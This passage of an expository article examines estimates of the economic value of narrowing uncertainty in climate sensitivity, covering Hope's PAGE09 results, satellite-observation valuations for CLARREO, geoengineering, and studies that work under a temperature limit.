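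### Why Hope priced TCR

PAGE2002 took ECS as an input, but PAGE09 calculates it from TCR and the response time of warming, R, in years:

ECS = TCR / (1 − (R/70)(1 − e^(−70/R)))

With the average values, a TCR of 1.7°C and a response time of 35 years, ECS comes out at 2.99°C. The same ECS can result from a planet that warms a lot and quickly or from one that warms less at first and keeps going for longer. In the 2012 slides, Hope raised the mean ECS from 3°C to 4°C in each of these two ways, keeping emissions on a path without new climate policy:

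| | Through a higher TCR | Through a slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TCR | 2.27°C | 1.7°C |
| Mean response time | 35 years | 57 years |
| Mean ECS | 4.0°C | 4.0°C |
| Mean warming in 2100 | 5.3°C | 4.4°C |
| Mean total effect | $821 trillion | $591 trillion |

In this model, two worlds with the same ECS of 4°C differ by $230 trillion. A government that knew only the exact ECS couldn't tell which of the two it was in, so it would still lack much of the information that matters for policy.

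Hope also ranks TCR first among the inputs by effect on the social cost of carbon, ahead of the discount rate, with the response time fourth. Climate research supports the choice of TCR for this century. Millar, Otto and colleagues (2015) found that the IPCC's 2013 revisions to TCR changed projections for the next hundred years more than its revisions to ECS did.

Hope's results suggest that learning of a high TCR would change policy much more than learning of a low one. Carbon Brief's *Reconciling the science, economics and policy of climate sensitivity* reports Hope's finding that a TCR of 1.4°C instead of 1.8°C lowers the social cost of carbon from about $100 to $80 a tonne. In the experiment with a higher TCR, a 0.57°C increase in the mean doubled the social cost of carbon, from $106 to $215. The discontinuity probably explains part of this. Without the increase in TCR, mean warming in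 2100 is 3.9°C, which at the average settings gives an 18% chance of a discontinuity. At 5.3°C, the chance is 46%.

### The price of ten years

Hope's two results contain two different prices. Halving the range is worth about ten trillion dollars compared with leaving it as it is. Halving it by 2020 instead of 2030 is worth only the difference between $10.3 trillion and $9.7 trillion, which is $0.6 trillion, or about $60 billion for each year. (Since both totals are rounded, the yearly figure could be anywhere from $50 billion to $70 billion.)

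Nordhaus and Popp's figure is a price of the second kind, so it is comparable to Hope's $60 billion. Hope's figure is 30 to 60 times as large before correcting for inflation, a much smaller gap than the headline figures suggest. However, his is the value of halving the uncertainty about one input, while theirs is the value of eliminating it for every input. Hope's figure tends to be higher because his damages include the discontinuity and PAGE09 discounts future losses less than the models of the 1990s did.

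A ten-year delay in resolving the uncertainty lowers Hope's value by only 6%, whereas discounting at 3% would lower it by about a quarter if the whole gain arrived ten years late. The loss is smaller because, as in Peck and Teisberg's results, the best paths differ little in the early decades.

The second price is the relevant one for a research programme, because Bauer and colleagues estimate that routine observations up to 2050 will more than halve the range for TCR anyway. Research that halved the range in 2030 would do so at most about twenty years earlier than those observations, and at $60 billion a year that lead is worth about $1.2 trillion. This figure is rough because the cost of each further year of delay could well rise.

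Cambridge Judge Business School's *Improving climate modelling* (2014) describes a study by Hope that was used in the business case for a £97 million supercomputer at the Met Office, the British weather service. Hope estimated that better information about a key component of climate sensitivity was worth about $590 billion worldwide. This figure probably represents the same ten years as the $0.6 trillion gap, since the two are so close. The supercomputer would only raise the chance of getting the information sooner, and Britain would receive only part of the benefit, so the gain credited to the machine was just under £1 billion, about ten times its cost.

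### What happens if nobody re-optimises

Step 3 assumes that the world changes its emissions in response to the new information. Hope acknowledges that the ten trillion dollars "will only be realised if appropriate action is taken" to re-optimise emissions when the information arrives. The value is zero if emissions stay on the old path.

Hope replies that better information may still be valuable to people and governments who do "not act optimally in conditions of great uncertainty". The argument seems to be that uncertainty is one reason they choose badly, so reducing it would improve their choices even if they never reach the best path. This is plausible, but Hope does not quantify the gain. It could be larger than ten trillion dollars if the information ended a very bad policy, or close to nothing if governments are slow to cut emissions for reasons unrelated to TCR.

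### A similar calculation for solar geoengineering

In *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022) used a different model and reached figures of the same order. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. It could lower the average temperature but would overcorrect in some regions and undercorrect in others. Harding and colleagues estimated the value of learning how well it works.

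The study extends DICE so that the planner can also choose how much geoengineering to use and how much carbon dioxide to remove from the air. It measures the efficacy of geoengineering as an angle. At 0°, the regional effects of geoengineering are the exact opposite of those of greenhouse gases, so it could cancel all the damage. The wider the angle, the worse the match. The study uses five possible values between 2° and 47°, which would allow geoengineering to reduce damage by between 99% and 45%.

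Harding and colleagues compare learning climate sensitivity with never learning it, counting consumption from 2020 to 2200 discounted at 3% a year. Learning it exactly in 2020 is worth about $9.3 trillion. Most of that comes from lower climate damage, with a smaller share from savings on emissions cuts. Reducing the standard deviation by a third by 2030 is worth about $4.5 trillion, or roughly half the value of perfect information. The variance formula gives 56% for the same reduction, so it is a fairly good approximation in a full model too.

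Delay costs little here too. The $9.3 trillion falls almost linearly to about $5 trillion if the planner doesn't learn the angle until 2120, a loss of about $43 billion per year of delay. Geoengineering acts quickly, which helps a planner who learns late. When geoengineering is unavailable, the climate's inertia makes the value of knowing ECS fall faster.

For comparison, Harding and colleagues ran the same calculation for ECS, again with five possible values and perfect information in 2020. Knowing ECS is worth about $18 trillion if geoengineering is unavailable and about $6 trillion if it is available. The value falls by two thirds in this model because a planner who discovers late that sensitivity is high can still use geoengineering to limit the damage. The value of knowing climate sensitivity therefore depends on what other options people have for responding if it turns out to be high.

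If halving the range provides 69% of the value of perfect information, Hope's estimate implies that knowing TCR exactly would be worth about $15 trillion, close to the $18 trillion for ECS without geoengineering. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two models use different damages and value knowledge of different measures of warming. Harding and colleagues also say that their own figures could be off by a factor of three or more.

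They also considered planners who are certain of something false, which bears on Hope's reply about governments that don't act optimally. A planner who is certain that geoengineering works perfectly, when the true angle is 45°, and who never learns otherwise, loses about $115 trillion. The opposite mistake costs about $95 trillion. Both losses are around ten times the value of resolving uncertainty for an unbiased planner. But if the planner is uncertain as well as biased, and learns the truth in 2050, the bias costs at most $1.9 trillion. Correcting a false belief is therefore worth around $100 trillion only if the planner would otherwise have held it indefinitely.

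## Pricing a satellite system that would detect warming sooner

Hope gave dates by which better knowledge might arrive and suggested that high-resolution climate models would supply it, but he did not model how. In *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (2013), Roger Cooke of Resources for the Future, Bruce Wielicki of NASA's Langley Research Center and colleagues instead started with a particular instrument. They asked what a more accurate set of satellites would be worth compared with the ones already in orbit. With the better satellites, governments would become sure of rapid warming years earlier, and so would cut emissions years earlier.

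Their example is CLARREO, the Climate Absolute Radiance and Refractivity Observatory, a mission the US National Academies had recommended to NASA. It would measure the heat and sunlight leaving the Earth accurately enough to serve as a standard for other satellites. Wielicki (2019) explains that weather instruments typically measure temperature to within 0.3°C, while tracking climate change from decade to decade requires accuracy to within 0.03°C.

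### How long a trend takes to show

Global temperature goes up and down from year to year for natural reasons, such as the swing between El Niño and La Niña. Satellites add errors of their own. Their calibration drifts, a replacement instrument reads slightly differently from the old one, and an orbit covers some places and times of day better than others. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, put all of this into one formula for the error in a measured trend:

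σ² = 12 (V₁τ₁ + V₂τ₂ + V₃τ₃) / t³

Here t is the number of years of observation and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the trend, in degrees per year. V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the variances of natural variability, calibration error and orbital sampling error. Each τ is roughly how many years the corresponding error persists. Persistence matters because an instrument that reads 0.1°C too warm this year will probably do so next year too, so the second reading adds little information.

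The cube comes from fitting a straight line through the readings. A longer record has more independent readings, which reduces the variance by a factor of t. The readings also span more time, so an error of a given size tilts the line less, which reduces the variance by a further factor of t².

For a given accuracy, the waiting time is therefore proportional to the cube root of the noise (the sum in brackets). If better calibration cuts the noise to a quarter, a 30-year wait becomes 30 × (1/4)^(1/3), or about 19 years. Cutting the noise to an eighth would still leave a 15-year wait. Since no instrument can remove natural variability, even a perfect satellite would need a long record.

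### From a signal to a sum of money

The calculation assumes that emissions follow business as usual, with no climate policy, until the satellites show with 95% confidence that the planet is warming by at least 0.2°C per decade. That requires a measured trend above 0.2 + 1.65 × 10σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the trend in °C per year, 1.65 standard deviations gives the 95% confidence, and the 10 converts years to decades. The world then switches to one of three lower-emissions paths from a 2008 book by Nordhaus.

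| Path | Emissions in 2055 | Emissions in 2095 | Warming by 2095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.4°C |
| DICE optimal | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.6°C |
| 2.5°C limit | 10.1 | 1.7 | 2.5°C |
| Stern | 3.6 | 0.1 | 1.7°C |

Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon a year. The warming is for an ECS of 3°C and a world that follows each path from the start. The DICE optimal path is the best one in DICE for that sensitivity, and the Stern path has the steep cuts associated with the Stern Review.

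The steps are then:

1. Draw a value of ECS from the prior. Cooke and colleagues took theirs from the US government's 2010 guidance on the social cost of carbon. Its median is about 3°C, and it puts a 10% chance on values above 6°C, much more than the IPCC's 2021 range would allow.
2. Use DICE to calculate how fast a planet with that sensitivity warms, and find the year in which each satellite system would give the signal.
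3. Switch to a lower path in the year of CLARREO's signal and, in a separate run, in the year of the existing satellites' signal.
4. Calculate the present value of the damages in both runs (and in later versions the abatement costs) and take the difference.
5. Repeat for many draws and average the differences.

The date of the signal also narrows the range of possible ECS values. Suppose CLARREO starts observing in 2020 and gives its signal in 2040. If ECS were above 4.7°C, the signal would have come by 2035, and if it were below 3.4°C, the signal would not have come yet, so ECS must lie between 3.4°C and 4.7°C. The existing satellites would give a signal in 2040 only if ECS were 8.5°C or more, in which case CLARREO would have given its signal by 2035. If ECS is below 2°C, neither system gives a signal within the period of the analysis.

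Policymakers in the calculation do nothing for decades, mostly because they can't yet be 95% sure that warming exceeds the threshold. With an ECS of 3°C, it exceeds the threshold from the beginning, since the planet in DICE already warms by 0.25°C between 2015 and 2025.

### From averted damages to a real option

The 2013 study counted only damages. With a 3% discount rate and a switch to the DICE optimal path, CLARREO would avert $11.67 trillion more in damage than the existing satellites, in 2008 dollars. Other assumptions about the decision gave values from $2 trillion to $30 trillion. In 2016, Cooke and colleagues also subtracted the cost of abatement, and the value for the same path fell to $5.93 trillion.

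Abatement costs may not explain the whole drop, because the 2016 study also changed how it represents an emissions cut. The earlier study used what Cooke and colleagues call a "production shock", and the yearly damages they print for each path look odd. In 2095, damage on the DICE optimal path is 13% of damage under business as usual. If damage grows with the square of warming, it should be about 58%, since warming is 2.6°C instead of 3.4°C. On the Stern path, damage is zero from 2095 onward, although the planet is still 1.7°C warmer than before industrialization.

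The published figures fit well if damage is proportional to both each year's emissions and the square of warming. That could happen if cutting emissions shrinks the economy, leaving less output for warming to destroy. Any switch to lower emissions would then appear to avert far more damage than it would.

The net benefits from 2016 seem to be free of this problem. Switching to the DICE optimal path on CLARREO's signal brings a net benefit of $31.9 trillion, and abatement on that path costs about $20 trillion in total, so the averted damage can't be much more than $52 trillion. The 2013 results, reprinted in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016), imply about $156 trillion in averted damage. The $5.93 trillion is therefore the more trustworthy of the two values.

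The estimates so far assume the lower path is set in advance. The 2016 study also let policymakers choose among the paths after the signal arrives, when they can infer something about ECS from its date. Economists call this right to choose later a real option. The real option value of CLARREO is the extra net benefit of choosing a path when CLARREO gives its signal rather than when the existing satellites do. It is $16.7 trillion at a 2.5% discount rate, $9.0 trillion at 3%, and $1.07 trillion at 5%.

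Most of this value comes from leaving business as usual sooner. Committing in advance to the 2.5°C path would already be worth $8.33 trillion, so being able to choose a path adds only about $0.67 trillion. In the worked example at the start, by contrast, all of the gain came from matching the policy to the sensitivity.

The $9.0 trillion estimate could be too high because, for each signal year, the calculation uses the path on which CLARREO's advantage over the existing satellites is largest, whereas a government would choose the path with the largest net benefit. The effect is probably small, since both rules give the 2.5°C path at a 3% discount rate when averaged over all sensitivities.

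*Economic Value of Narrowing the Uncertainty in Climate Sensitivity* notes that the two satellite studies and Hope's all estimate a value of roughly $10 trillion. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Hope's total is for halving the uncertainty rather than leaving it as it is, while CLARREO's is for getting the same signal sooner. In *What is the Correct Level of National Investment in Climate Science?*, Wielicki, Cooke and colleagues estimate that CLARREO would provide that signal 15 to 20 years sooner. Dividing $9.0 trillion by that lead gives $450 billion to $600 billion for each year of earlier knowledge, up to ten times the $60 billion implied by Hope's results.

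### Watching clouds instead of temperature

Clouds account for most of the uncertainty about ECS, so Cooke and colleagues next asked how much measuring them directly would be worth. Low clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If warming reduces them, the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms further. The relevant measure is shortwave cloud radiative forcing, the effect of clouds on reflected sunlight, which averages about 50 watts per square metre.

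The cloud study by Cooke and colleagues sets every other feedback to its average across climate models. Leaving out the change in reflected sunlight from clouds, the planet would then shed 1.55 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. If c is the extra sunlight absorbed per degree because clouds change, then

ECS = 3.7 / (1.55 − c)

ECS would be 2.4°C if c were zero, 3°C if c were 0.32, and 4.5°C if c were 0.73. At 0.3°C of warming per decade and a c of 0.32, the satellites have to detect a change in the clouds' effect of about 0.1 watts per square metre each decade, or 0.19% of the total.

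The existing instruments for this job belong to a NASA system called CERES (Clouds and the Earth's Radiant Energy System). CLARREO would not replace them. It would pass over the same places at the same time and correct their calibration. With the values that Cooke and colleagues use, the noise terms in the trend formula are:

| Source of noise | CERES alone | CERES calibrated by CLARREO |
|---|---|---|
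| Natural variability | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Calibration | 10.00 | 0.23 |
| Orbital sampling | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Total | 10.29 | 0.56 |

(The units are squared percentages multiplied by years.)

Calibration error accounts for nearly all the noise in the existing system. CLARREO would reduce the total noise by a factor of about 18, which shortens the wait for a signal by a factor of about 2.6, the cube root of 18. The full calculation gives a similar result. For an ECS between 4.0°C and 5.9°C, the signal would come in 2040 with the calibrated system, after 20 years, and between 2070 and 2080 with CERES alone, after 50 to 60 years.

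At a 3% discount rate, the real option value of the cloud measurements is $19.9 trillion, roughly double the $9.0 trillion for temperature. The temperature signal generally comes earlier under both systems, so CLARREO speeds up its detection by less. About 60% of the cloud value comes from climate sensitivities for which CLARREO would detect the signal between 2035 and 2045.

Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2019), in *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, compared the two systems and again expected the cloud system to be worth more. But according to a note in the paper, the comparison isn't quite even, because it assumes that cloud instruments stay in use for ten years and temperature instruments for only five. Calibration errors therefore persist longer in the cloud record, and CLARREO has more to correct.

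The trend formula gives an idea of how much this matters. If five years is used for both cloud systems and the trend is steady, CLARREO would need 18.6 years instead of 20 to detect the same signal, and CERES alone would need 42 years instead of about 53. CLARREO's lead would shrink from 33 years to 24. Clouds are probably still the better thing to measure, but they may not be worth twice as much.

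The cloud study also attributes all the uncertainty about ECS to changes in the sunlight that clouds reflect. Cooke and colleagues question whether clouds alone could plausibly produce an ECS of 10°C. If other feedbacks are uncertain too, a given cloud trend is weaker evidence about ECS than the formula implies.

### What a later launch costs

Cooke and colleagues write that launching CLARREO ten years later would reduce its value by 27%, and that each year of delay costs $250 billion. These figures are inconsistent if both start from $11.67 trillion, because 27% of that is $3.15 trillion, or $315 billion for each year of delay.

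In the underlying results, launching in 2030 instead of 2020 lowers the value from $11.67 trillion to $9.16 trillion. The loss of $2.51 trillion is about $250 billion a year, as stated, but it is 21.5% of the original value. The 27% figure seems to come from mistakenly dividing the loss by the $9.16 trillion that remains.

The same group has given inconsistent figures elsewhere. Mlynczak, Wielicki and colleagues (2015), in *Observing climate change from space*, put the cost of delay at $650 billion a year, and Wielicki (2016) put it at $400 billion, although both presentations start from $11.7 trillion. Wielicki's 2019 article gives about $500 billion. Scientia (2018), a magazine that profiled the work, reported a range of $250 billion to $570 billion.

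The top of that range matches the cloud study, where the value falls from $19.89 trillion for a 2020 launch to $14.15 trillion for a 2030 launch, or by $574 billion per year of delay. For a 2040 launch, it falls to $8.25 trillion. Each five-year delay costs about $3 trillion, which is a larger percentage of the remaining value each time.

The $250 billion figure relies on the 2013 study's doubtful damage estimates. The cloud study subtracts abatement costs, which makes its figure sounder in that respect, but both figures assume that the world continues with business as usual while it waits.

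### The bill for observing

Wielicki and colleagues compared the benefits with the cost of a complete climate observing system, of which CLARREO would be one part, rather than with the price of CLARREO alone. They argue that no society would base such a decision on a single set of instruments, so the benefits should be credited to the whole system. Wielicki counts about 50 essential climate variables, compared with 5 for weather prediction. Most of the 50 have at most two independent observing systems, and some have none.

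Nobody has designed such a system, so its cost is a rough guess. The world spends about $4 billion a year on climate research. Slides from a 2019 webinar at the European Institute on Economics and the Environment (EIEE) use a figure of an extra $10 billion a year, which has a present value of $200 billion to $250 billion over 30 years. Dividing $11.7 trillion by that present value gives the group's usual figure for the return, about $50 per dollar. Wielicki's 2019 article puts the extra cost at $8 billion a year and the return at between $25 and $100 per dollar.

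The fifty-to-one ratio uses the 2013 value, which leaves out the cost of abatement. The later estimate for the same path, $5.93 trillion, gives a return of $24 to $30 per dollar, and the real option value of $9.0 trillion gives $36 to $45. Even if the $9.0 trillion were twenty times too high, the system would still be worth more than it cost.

The comparison also sets the benefit of one instrument tracking one variable accurately against the cost of instruments that track dozens. Measurements of ice sheets or the carbon cycle would presumably have value too, which would raise the return. But governments that wait for many kinds of evidence to agree may act later than the date when CLARREO's record alone becomes convincing.

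For comparison, Wielicki cites an estimate that US weather forecasts return about $6 for each dollar spent. Forecasters can check such an estimate against past storms, whereas the return on CLARREO depends on a response that no government has yet made.

### What has flown so far

The valuation assumes that CLARREO launches in 2020 and that a replacement follows every five years. This has not happened. According to the *CLARREO Pathfinder Report*, NASA received money in 2016 for a smaller mission to demonstrate the technology, with one year of operation on the International Space Station and another for analysis. Early plans left open whether this Pathfinder would carry both an infrared instrument and a reflected-sunlight instrument, or just one of them. Only the reflected-sunlight instrument went ahead.

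Pathfinder therefore tests the part of CLARREO that matters for clouds. The infrared instrument, on which the temperature study depends, has not flown.

NASA reports that Pathfinder launched on 15 May 2026 and that a robotic arm installed it on the station a week later. DTU (2026), the Danish technical university that supplied part of the technology, attributes a postponement to commercial launches that moved ahead in the queue for the same type of rocket. The instrument made its first measurements that summer, during a five-minute pass over western Canada. When NASA announced the measurements, it expected several more months of tests.

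NASA describes the instrument as five to ten times more accurate than existing sensors. NASA's target for its uncertainty is 0.3% to 0.6% (one standard deviation), while the cloud study assumed 0.15% for CLARREO. If the instrument's target uncertainty carried over directly to the cloud record, then by the trend formula CERES alone would take 1.4 to 2 times as long as the calibrated system to detect a trend, compared with 2.6 times in the study.

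A year of data can't reveal a trend. Because of the cube in the formula, the error in a trend measured over one year is about 164 times the error in a trend measured over thirty. Pathfinder can show that calibrating other satellites from orbit works, and it can improve their records while it lasts. It is designed to have about an even chance of surviving for four years. NASA or another agency would have to keep such instruments flying for decades to achieve the earlier detection that Cooke and colleagues priced.

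### A rule that rewards stubbornness

Cooke and colleagues present the trigger as a thought experiment for comparing instruments, not a prediction of what governments will do. That is a reasonable defence, but this particular trigger has strange effects on the system's estimated value.

Raising the threshold from 0.2°C to 0.3°C per decade increases CLARREO's value from $11.67 trillion to $14.36 trillion. Wielicki, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Monetizing the Value of Science Missions*, acknowledge that it increases total climate damage at the same time. Demanding more certainty has a similar effect. In the cloud study, the value is $17.2 trillion if policymakers want 90% confidence and $22.8 trillion if they wait for a signal of 2.3 standard deviations, which is about 99%. (Cooke and colleagues label it 97.5%.)

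A more demanding rule delays the existing satellites' signal by more years than it delays CLARREO's. Policymakers who insist on more proof therefore do worse under both systems, but the gap between the systems widens. Part of the satellite's calculated value thus reflects how badly the rule performs without it. At a very high threshold, however, hardly any signal arrives in time, and the cloud value falls to about $2 trillion.

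Changing the trigger, the confidence level or the lower path alone moves the value by roughly 30% at most, which is why Wielicki and colleagues describe the results as stable. Making all three changes at once raises the 2013 value by 74%, to $20.3 trillion.

A policy that waits for a fixed trigger also makes no use of most of what people already know. In the cloud study, the signal never comes if ECS is below 3.2°C, which has a 57% chance under the prior. With an ECS of 3°C, the standard best estimate, the world would stay on business as usual and warm by about 4°C by 2115, even though the DICE optimal path is optimal for exactly that sensitivity. Policymakers who weighed the probabilities would adopt something like that path without waiting for the signal.

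### No policy until the signal

The baseline matters even more than the trigger. Hope and the economists of the 1990s measured the value of better information against the best policy people could choose without it, whereas Cooke and colleagues compare ending business as usual earlier with ending it later.

In the worked example, perfect information appears to be worth $8.1 trillion instead of $2.5 trillion if policymakers cut no emissions until they learn the sensitivity. The extra $5.6 trillion is the gain from the best single cut, which they could make without the information.

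At a 3% discount rate, the satellite results also show that leaving business as usual at all is worth about five times as much as leaving it earlier because of CLARREO. Switching to the 2.5°C path when the existing satellites give their signal is worth $42.6 trillion compared with never switching. Switching on CLARREO's signal is worth $50.9 trillion, which is $8.3 trillion more. If governments had adopted the 2.5°C path in 2020 without waiting for any satellite, they would probably have gained even more.

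Wielicki accepts that a rapid shift away from carbon emissions, or a sudden drop in the price of renewable energy, would reduce the value. He also lists omitted effects that would raise it, including ocean acidification, the loss of species and faster sea-level rise. Including them would increase the damage that a better policy could avert, but the benefit of having a policy still wouldn't be a benefit of information.

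### Four paths and a cliff

Limiting the choice to four emissions paths probably understates the value of being able to choose. With only three alternatives to business as usual, policymakers can make little use of knowing whether ECS is 3.5°C or 4.5°C. Cooke and colleagues expect a full optimisation to give a larger real option value. That is plausible, but choosing among the existing paths gains $0.67 trillion, which suggests the increase would not be dramatic.

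The switch is unrealistic because emissions drop at once to the new path's level for that year. In 2045, a switch to the Stern path would cut them by three quarters, from 16.7 to 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon. The paths also don't account for the carbon emitted before the switch, so a world that switches late to the 2.5°C path will overshoot 2.5°C.

Like Yohe's model, the calculation leaves out the cost of closing power stations early, so it undervalues an early signal. This bias is in the opposite direction from the one caused by the missing climate policy, but nobody has estimated its size for CLARREO.

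### Reading sensitivity from a trend

The calculation also makes ECS too easy to infer from warming, because in DICE a given emissions path and ECS produce exactly one rate of warming. In reality, a planet with high sensitivity and heavy aerosol cooling can warm at the same rate as one with lower sensitivity and less cooling. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the total human influence on the planet's heat balance is uncertain by a factor of three, mostly because of aerosols. They assume that a new observation or method will greatly reduce this uncertainty by 2020.

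That assumption was too optimistic, since aerosols still made the temperature record hard to interpret in the IPCC's 2021 assessment. CLARREO could measure the trend more accurately without resolving this ambiguity. A better aerosol instrument might be needed before the trend became useful, and part of the $9.0 trillion would then be attributable to that instrument.

Chance also matters, because a signal in 2040 implies an ECS between 3.4°C and 4.7°C only if each sensitivity has a single signal date. At 4.7°C the signal comes just after 15 years, and at 3.4°C it comes after 20. By the trend formula, the error after 15 years is 1.54 times the error after 20. If warming is steady in both cases, the two trends therefore differ by only about 0.9 standard deviations of the 20-year measurement. A run of warm or cool years could easily produce a signal in 2040 even if the ECS were outside the range.

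In the noisy records that Bauer and colleagues simulated, the range for a high ECS is still 2.9°C wide in 2100, while in the CLARREO example the range is 1.3°C wide in 2040. The studies use different measurements, and CLARREO's would be better, but most of the difference in width probably comes from what DICE leaves out.

The temperature study also compares CLARREO only with the infrared sounders on weather satellites. Wielicki himself counts seven systems that observe surface air temperature, including ground stations, ocean buoys, ships and balloons, and he says that together they let scientists find and remove most errors. With these systems, people would learn the rate of warming sooner than with the infrared sounders alone, so CLARREO's lead would be shorter. No comparable set of backups exists for measuring the sunlight that clouds reflect, so this objection applies much less to the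 cloud measurements that Pathfinder is now testing.

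## Estimates made when policy must meet a temperature limit

The estimates described so far all depend on a damage function. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments instead set a temperature limit, agreeing to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Some economists likewise take a limit as given and look for the cheapest emissions path that stays below it.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) determines how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before reaching a temperature limit. If ECS is low, emissions can fall slowly and cheaply. A planner who doesn't know ECS has to prepare for a high value, and may pay for cuts that turn out to be unnecessary. Under a limit, learning ECS is therefore valuable mainly because it saves abatement costs.

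### Preparing for the worst case

Suppose ECS is low, middle or high, with equal probability, and staying below 2°C costs $1, $2 or $10 trillion respectively. A path strict enough for one value is also strict enough for any lower one, and it costs the same whatever the sensitivity turns out to be. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Cost in trillions of dollars | Low ECS | Middle ECS | High ECS | Average |
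|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path that stays below 2°C, knowing ECS | 1 | 2 | 10 | 4.33 |
| One path that stays below 2°C in all three cases | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One path that stays below 2°C in two cases out of three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the limit must hold in every case, a planner who doesn't know ECS pays $10 trillion, while one who knows it pays $4.33 trillion on average. Perfect information is therefore worth $5.67 trillion, all of it from spending less in the low and middle cases. In the earlier worked example, half of the gain came from cutting emissions more when sensitivity was high.

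The variance formula no longer applies either. The value of resolving the uncertainty is now the cost of meeting the limit in the worst case minus the average cost of meeting it, so it depends heavily on the highest sensitivity the modeller includes.

### Trillions of dollars a year

In *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty*, Mori and Shiogama (2018) made this kind of calculation with MARIA (Multiregional Approach for Resource and Industry Allocation), an integrated assessment model. MARIA covers energy and land use in more detail than DICE, including nuclear reactors, carbon capture and the competition between food and energy crops. It keeps a quadratic damage function, but every emissions path must also stay within a temperature limit.

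Mori and Shiogama took the spread of ECS across climate models, cut it into eight equally likely slices and used the median of each. The eight values run from 2.285°C to 4.725°C. They then compared three planners:

- One knows ECS from the start.
- One learns gradually. By 2040 three neighbouring values remain possible, by 2050 only two, and the exact value becomes known after 2100.
- One never learns, and follows a single plan for investment and energy.

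Mori and Shiogama base the pace of gradual learning on an experiment that used the output of 14 climate models as future temperature records. Observations up to 2039 removed more than 60% of the uncertainty about warming in the 2090s. Mori and Shiogama apply a similar reduction to ECS, which is optimistic because temperature records reduce uncertainty about ECS more slowly than uncertainty about this century's warming.

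The table gives the extra world output compared with never learning, in 2005 dollars.

| Limit | Full information from the start | Gradual learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | $116 trillion (0.8% of output) | $109 trillion (0.75%) | $8 trillion |
| 2°C | $528 trillion (3.9%) | $298 trillion (2.2%) | $230 trillion |

These amounts are so large partly because they are undiscounted sums over the century. Mori and Shiogama chose a zero discount rate because they doubt that ordinary discounting suits research, whose results often appear many years later. They also give yearly figures for the 2°C limit, $5.87 trillion with full information and $3.31 trillion with gradual learning. These are the totals divided by 90, so they are the average gain per year, not the value of learning one year sooner.

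If the $528 trillion arrived in 90 equal annual amounts, discounting at the 3% a year that Harding and colleagues used would reduce it to about $182 trillion, ten times the value they found for knowing ECS without geoengineering. The true present value is probably lower, since the gains should grow with the economy and therefore come late.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how expensive the limit is to meet. In MARIA, the expected cost of climate policy peaks at about 11% of world output without learning, 8.5% with gradual learning and 6% with full information. The planner who never learns has to cut emissions deeply from the start, and if ECS proves to be low, the world warms by only about 1.85°C. This planner also chooses a different mix of technologies, with a lot of energy from biomass and little carbon capture, which is expensive and would be unnecessary with a low ECS.

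The last column of the table is the most relevant to research, since some learning will happen anyway. Full knowledge now instead of gradual learning is worth about 30 times as much under the 2°C limit as under the 2.5°C limit, because the tighter limit requires expensive emissions cuts before 2040. Under the 2.5°C limit, information that arrives in 2040 is still in time for most of the decisions that depend on it. Peck and Teisberg's conclusion that there is no hurry to learn therefore doesn't apply under a strict limit.

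But in the 2°C run, MARIA found no path that met the limit with the two highest values of ECS, 4.055°C and 4.725°C, so Mori and Shiogama allowed 2.5°C of warming in those cases. Without this exception, the run would have produced no result. The most expensive case was therefore an ECS of 3.695°C, the highest value still held to 2°C. Part of the $528 trillion probably comes from the looser limit a planner gets on learning that ECS is 4.7°C. MARIA also could not meet a 1.5°C limit with any ECS above 3°C.

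### How information can have a negative value

When the limit can't be met in some cases, modelers often require only a certain chance of meeting it, such as a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. In the small example, the planner can then ignore the high case and follow the path that costs $2 trillion.

Suppose this planner is about to learn ECS. Staying below 2°C costs $1 trillion if ECS is low and $2 trillion if it is middle. If ECS is high, the $2 trillion path has no chance of success, so it no longer meets the 66% rule and the planner has to spend $10 trillion. The average cost rises from $2 trillion to $4.33 trillion, so perfect information is worth minus $2.33 trillion, and a planner who followed this rule would pay to stop the research.

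Under the rule, the planner can't ignore new information, as planners usually can. The rule allows policy to miss the temperature limit in a third of cases, but only while nobody knows which cases those are. If climate sensitivity is found to be high, the planner must spend more to meet the limit. This spending prevents warming, but the calculation omits that benefit because it counts only abatement costs.

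In the University of Hamburg doctoral thesis *Value of Information under Climate Targets*, Neubersch (2014) attributes the problem to a conflict between such rules and the standard axioms of rational choice. Neubersch also criticises studies that exclude the highest ECS values to avoid impossible cases, because those values are an essential part of the climate problem.

### Putting a price on overshoot

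Cost-risk analysis, which Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2011, replaces the ban on exceeding the temperature limit with a penalty. The planner can then weigh the penalty against the cost of staying under the limit, and is again free to leave the policy unchanged when new information arrives.

The simplest penalty is a fixed charge for any breach. With a charge of $6 trillion in the example, the best path without information is still the one that costs $2 trillion. It has a one-in-three chance of incurring the charge, so its expected cost is $4 trillion. A planner who knows ECS pays $1 trillion in the low case, $2 trillion in the middle case and the $6 trillion charge in the high case, an average of $3 trillion. Information is now worth $1 trillion.

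In the high case, however, this planner makes no cuts, because the charge is the same for a small breach as for a large one. Neubersch found the same behaviour in MIND-L, an integrated assessment model with a detailed energy sector. When the planner learned that ECS was in the top 10% of its distribution, emissions rose and temperatures climbed sharply, an outcome few people who want to limit warming to 2°C would choose.

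Neubersch therefore makes the penalty grow with the size and length of the overshoot. With T for the warming in a given year, the penalty for that year is

β × (T − 2) if T is above 2°C, and zero otherwise

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a limit and a probability, in this case a 66% chance of staying below 2°C.
2. Find the β for which the best path without learning just achieves that probability.
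3. Keep this β, let the planner learn ECS, and calculate the gain.

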